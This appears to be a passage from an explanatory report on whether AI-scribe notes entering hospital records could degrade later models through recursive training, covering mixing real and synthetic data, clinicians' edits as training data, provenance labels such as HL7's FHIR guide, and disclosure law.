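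The team tested three remedies by training GPT-2 on X-ray reports for four rounds: including real reports in every round, generating more synthetic reports, and filtering both kinds. A larger model, GPT-2 Large, helped select the synthetic reports most similar to real ones and the most unusual real reports. The model trained only on real reports had a perplexity of about 5.4.

| Training data in each round | Final perplexity on real reports | Different words in the output |
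|---|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic reports | 211.5 | 62 |
| 10,000 synthetic reports, rising to 25,000 | 346.6 | 84 |
| 5,000 reports, 25% real | 8.2 | 43 |
| 5,000 reports, 25% real, filtered | 8.1 | 93 |
| 5,000 reports, 50% real | 6.8 | – |
| 5,000 reports, 75% real | 6.2 | – |

Real data helped most. When a quarter of the reports were real, final perplexity was about 1.5 times its starting value instead of 39 times. Raising the share to three quarters helped only slightly more. He et al. still suggest that at least 50–75% real data may be necessary, partly because generated images kept a more realistic range of ages when 75% of the training images were real.

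More synthetic data didn't help. The team reports that it made matters worse, but the higher figure for the larger sets, 211.5, has a standard deviation of 209, so it is weak evidence of additional harm.

Filtering worked better for images than for text. A filtered set of images with 25% real data came close to the quality of an unfiltered set with 50%. For text, filtering raised the number of different words from 43 to only 93, which is at most 2.6% of the starting vocabulary (the paper gives this as 3,611 words in one place and 6,025 in another). That is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that mixing and filtering together "effectively preserves diversity."

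The unfiltered mixture with 25% real reports even ended with fewer words than the purely synthetic set. With real data, the model could still predict real reports, but its own reports did not become varied. The text generation settings probably contributed, because they allowed only the 50 most likely options at each step. This made rare terms less likely to reach the next round than the model's predicted probabilities alone would have.

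### How close hospitals come to these conditions

Full replacement of human records is a worst case, and He and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may be more gradual in practice. Hospitals keep their old notes, and laboratory machines and scanners keep adding results that no language model wrote. If a hospital trains a model on ten years of notes, with the same amount of text from each year, and AI wrote half of the last year's text, the AI share is 5%. If it uses only the last year, perhaps to cover new drugs, the share is 50%, which is still within the range where mixing in real data prevented most of the rise in perplexity.

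Clinicians' edits may also slow the decline. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews in which clinicians described changing everyday wording back into medical terms and cutting repetition. Such edits would restore some of the vocabulary the models lost, but not necessarily a symptom that the draft left out.

*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) is a closer parallel to hospital practice. Liu, Soni and Nguyen had three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rewrite 4.6 million real hospital notes. Each rewritten note started from a real patient's record, and there was only one round of rewriting. They then trained and tested prediction models on the original notes or on the rewritten ones.

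Predictions of whether a patient would die in the hospital or return within 30 days were about as accurate with the rewritten notes as with the originals. Assigning diagnosis codes, from about 8,000 possibilities, was harder with the rewritten notes, which had lost some detail. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrong codes, fell by 4–10%.

Long notes lost much of their detail when a model rewrote them. In a small check of notes with more than 2,000 words, a Llama model preserved only 31% of the facts when it rewrote the whole note at once, compared with 79% when it rewrote passages of about 150 words. Slightly more of its statements were wrong when it worked in passages. Adding rewritten notes to real ones helped a model learn rare diagnosis codes, so AI-written text can help with rare conditions if the real examples are kept.

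One round of careful rewriting thus does much less harm than four rounds of free invention. Neither study tested the intermediate case, in which each year's notes come from real visits, clinicians correct them, and a new model learns from the growing archive. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, which studied AI text in the charts that models summarize, also calls for simulations in which AI notes build up over several rounds.

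### How much of the record AI has drafted

Most published figures are counts of hospitals or users, not text. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* describes a study of more than 6,500 US hospitals, 42.4% of which used Epic's health record system. By June 2025, 62.6% of the Epic hospitals had adopted ambient AI, or about 27% of all hospitals in the study. A hospital counts as an adopter even if few of its doctors use the tool.

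*Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) found that 20.1% of visit notes at Vanderbilt's academic health system included ambient scribing by March 31, 2025, eleven weeks after its launch. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) reported that Cleveland Clinic clinicians who had used the scribe at least 50 times turned it on in 70% of eligible visits over a full year. Some of the second paper's authors work for the scribe's vendor.

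A note drafted by an AI scribe also contains text written by people. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* gives word counts for 248 notes. The scribe drafted 44,589 words, and clinicians deleted 2,274 and added 18,140. That should leave 60,455 words, but the final notes contained 54,140. Depending on which figures are right, the scribe wrote between about 66% and 78% of the final text.

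If the same share held at Vanderbilt, and notes with and without the scribe were equally long, AI would have written roughly 13–16% of the words in new visit notes in early 2025. The equivalent figure for established users at the Cleveland Clinic is about half. These are rough estimates for new outpatient notes at two large health systems, and the AI share of their full archives would be far lower.

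Copying makes AI-written text harder to count. The newsletter article *Who Is the Author of a Clinical Note?* describes a study of 23,630 hospital progress notes in which physicians had typed only about 18% of the text and nearly half came from earlier notes. An AI-drafted sentence can therefore appear in many later notes, including those by doctors who have never used an AI scribe. Even when a person wrote the copied text, it isn't a new observation.

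### When clinicians' corrections become training data

An AI-drafted record harms later models only if a developer trains on it, and there is little information on whether developers do. Using an AI scribe doesn't by itself put its notes into training data. The scribe in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, a study from Singapore General Hospital, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with no additional training. The hospital's notes could still enter another model's training data later.

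Vendors have a reason to train on edited notes, because each correction shows where a draft fell short. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 visits recorded with an ambient scribe. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one addition that the model's inputs didn't support. Most of the team work or interned at the scribe company Abridge.

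Such additions are often correct. Suppose a doctor reads a new potassium result after the visit and types it into the draft. This improves the note, but nobody mentioned potassium in the recording. A model trained on the recording and the finished note may learn to produce potassium results that have no basis in the recording.

To test this, Jeong and colleagues used hospital discharge summaries, because real edits to AI drafts aren't publicly available. GPT-5.5 edited three smaller models' drafts to match the content and style of clinicians' summaries. Each model then trained on its own edited drafts. After training, the models' summaries covered more of what clinicians had included, but they also contained more unsupported statements. On a five-point scale for accuracy, one model's score fell from 3.39 to 1.94.

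Removing the unsupported additions before training prevented most of this damage. In 8 of 10 cases checked by nurse practitioners, the original model's summaries were better supported than those of the model trained on all edits. The model trained on filtered edits matched or beat the original in 9 of 10. The sample is small and the edits were simulated, but the explanation is convincing.

This complicates the advice to keep human text in the training data. Human additions help prevent collapse by bringing in new facts, but they can also teach an AI scribe to make things up if the source of those facts is missing from the training data. A developer needs to know what information the model was given when it wrote the draft, as well as who wrote each sentence.

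### Labels for AI-drafted text

He and colleagues want health records to carry permanent tags on AI-generated content. The most developed technical proposal is HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*. HL7 is a standards organization, and FHIR is its format for exchanging health data as separate items, such as a lab result, a diagnosis or a document.

The draft guide has two levels. The first is a short code that means AI helped to produce or change an item. A conforming system must attach it to every item that AI has influenced in any way. The second is an optional, fuller provenance record, which can include the AI system and its version, the prompt, the patient data the system received and the person who checked the result. The code was also optional in an earlier HL7 draft, which warned that receiving systems would therefore always have to search for a provenance record.

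Fuller records would help when someone discovers a fault in a model. If the March version of an AI scribe turned out to confuse two drugs, a hospital could find every note that version had drafted and keep those notes out of a training set. With the basic label alone, a search would return every AI-assisted note from every product.

The guide is still a draft for trial use. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) describes a working version at two German medical practices with about ten doctors. The guide doesn't yet cover chains of AI systems, in which one transcribes the visit and another writes the note. The German developer handles such chains by saving the transcript separately, with its own label and provenance record.

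Many hospitals rely on ordinary sentences instead. University of Calgary guidance suggests a standard statement that the patient agreed to the scribe and that the clinician "reviewed and edited the final note for accuracy and completeness." A program could search for that wording, but it would be the same whether the clinician rewrote half the note or changed nothing. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that the scribe at Stanford fills four sections of a note that can also contain other text, and that another section records that a clinician reviewed it.

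### What the law requires

Laws requiring disclosure of AI text mostly protect the people who read it, not developers who may later train on it. California requires health care organizations to add a disclaimer to AI-generated information and tell patients how to reach a person, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*. Because the law concerns messages to patients and exempts those a licensed provider has read and reviewed, it doesn't help a developer sort through an archive of signed notes.

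The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty on providers of AI systems to mark generated text in a form that software can detect. It exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user put in. An AI scribe that turns a conversation into a structured note seems to do more than that, but a vendor could argue otherwise.

US federal policy is moving toward fewer requirements for health software. In October 2026, the government cut its certification criteria for this software to reduce the burden on developers, according to TechTarget's *Clinical documentation* news page. HL7's guide is voluntary unless a law, a contract or another standard makes it binding.

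### After a clinician edits the note

HL7's basic label doesn't show how much of an item AI wrote or whether a clinician reviewed it. If an AI scribe drafts a 200-word note for each of two doctors, and one rewrites 190 of the words while the other signs the draft unread, both notes carry the same label. Labels on individual fields help with structured data, such as a diagnosis code, but a paragraph that mixes AI and human writing may be a single field.

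A developer who excluded every note labeled as AI-drafted would also lose the clinicians' own additions and corrections. As AI scribes spread, the remaining notes would come mostly from doctors who don't use them, and those doctors' patients may differ from other patients. Keeping every labeled note would treat drafts that clinicians never read the same as drafts they rewrote.

Saving the draft along with the signed note would give developers much better information. University of California, Irvine, Health saved both in its pilot, so researchers could see which words clinicians had changed (*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, 2026). But comparing the two versions can't show whether a clinician checked the sentences that stayed the same.
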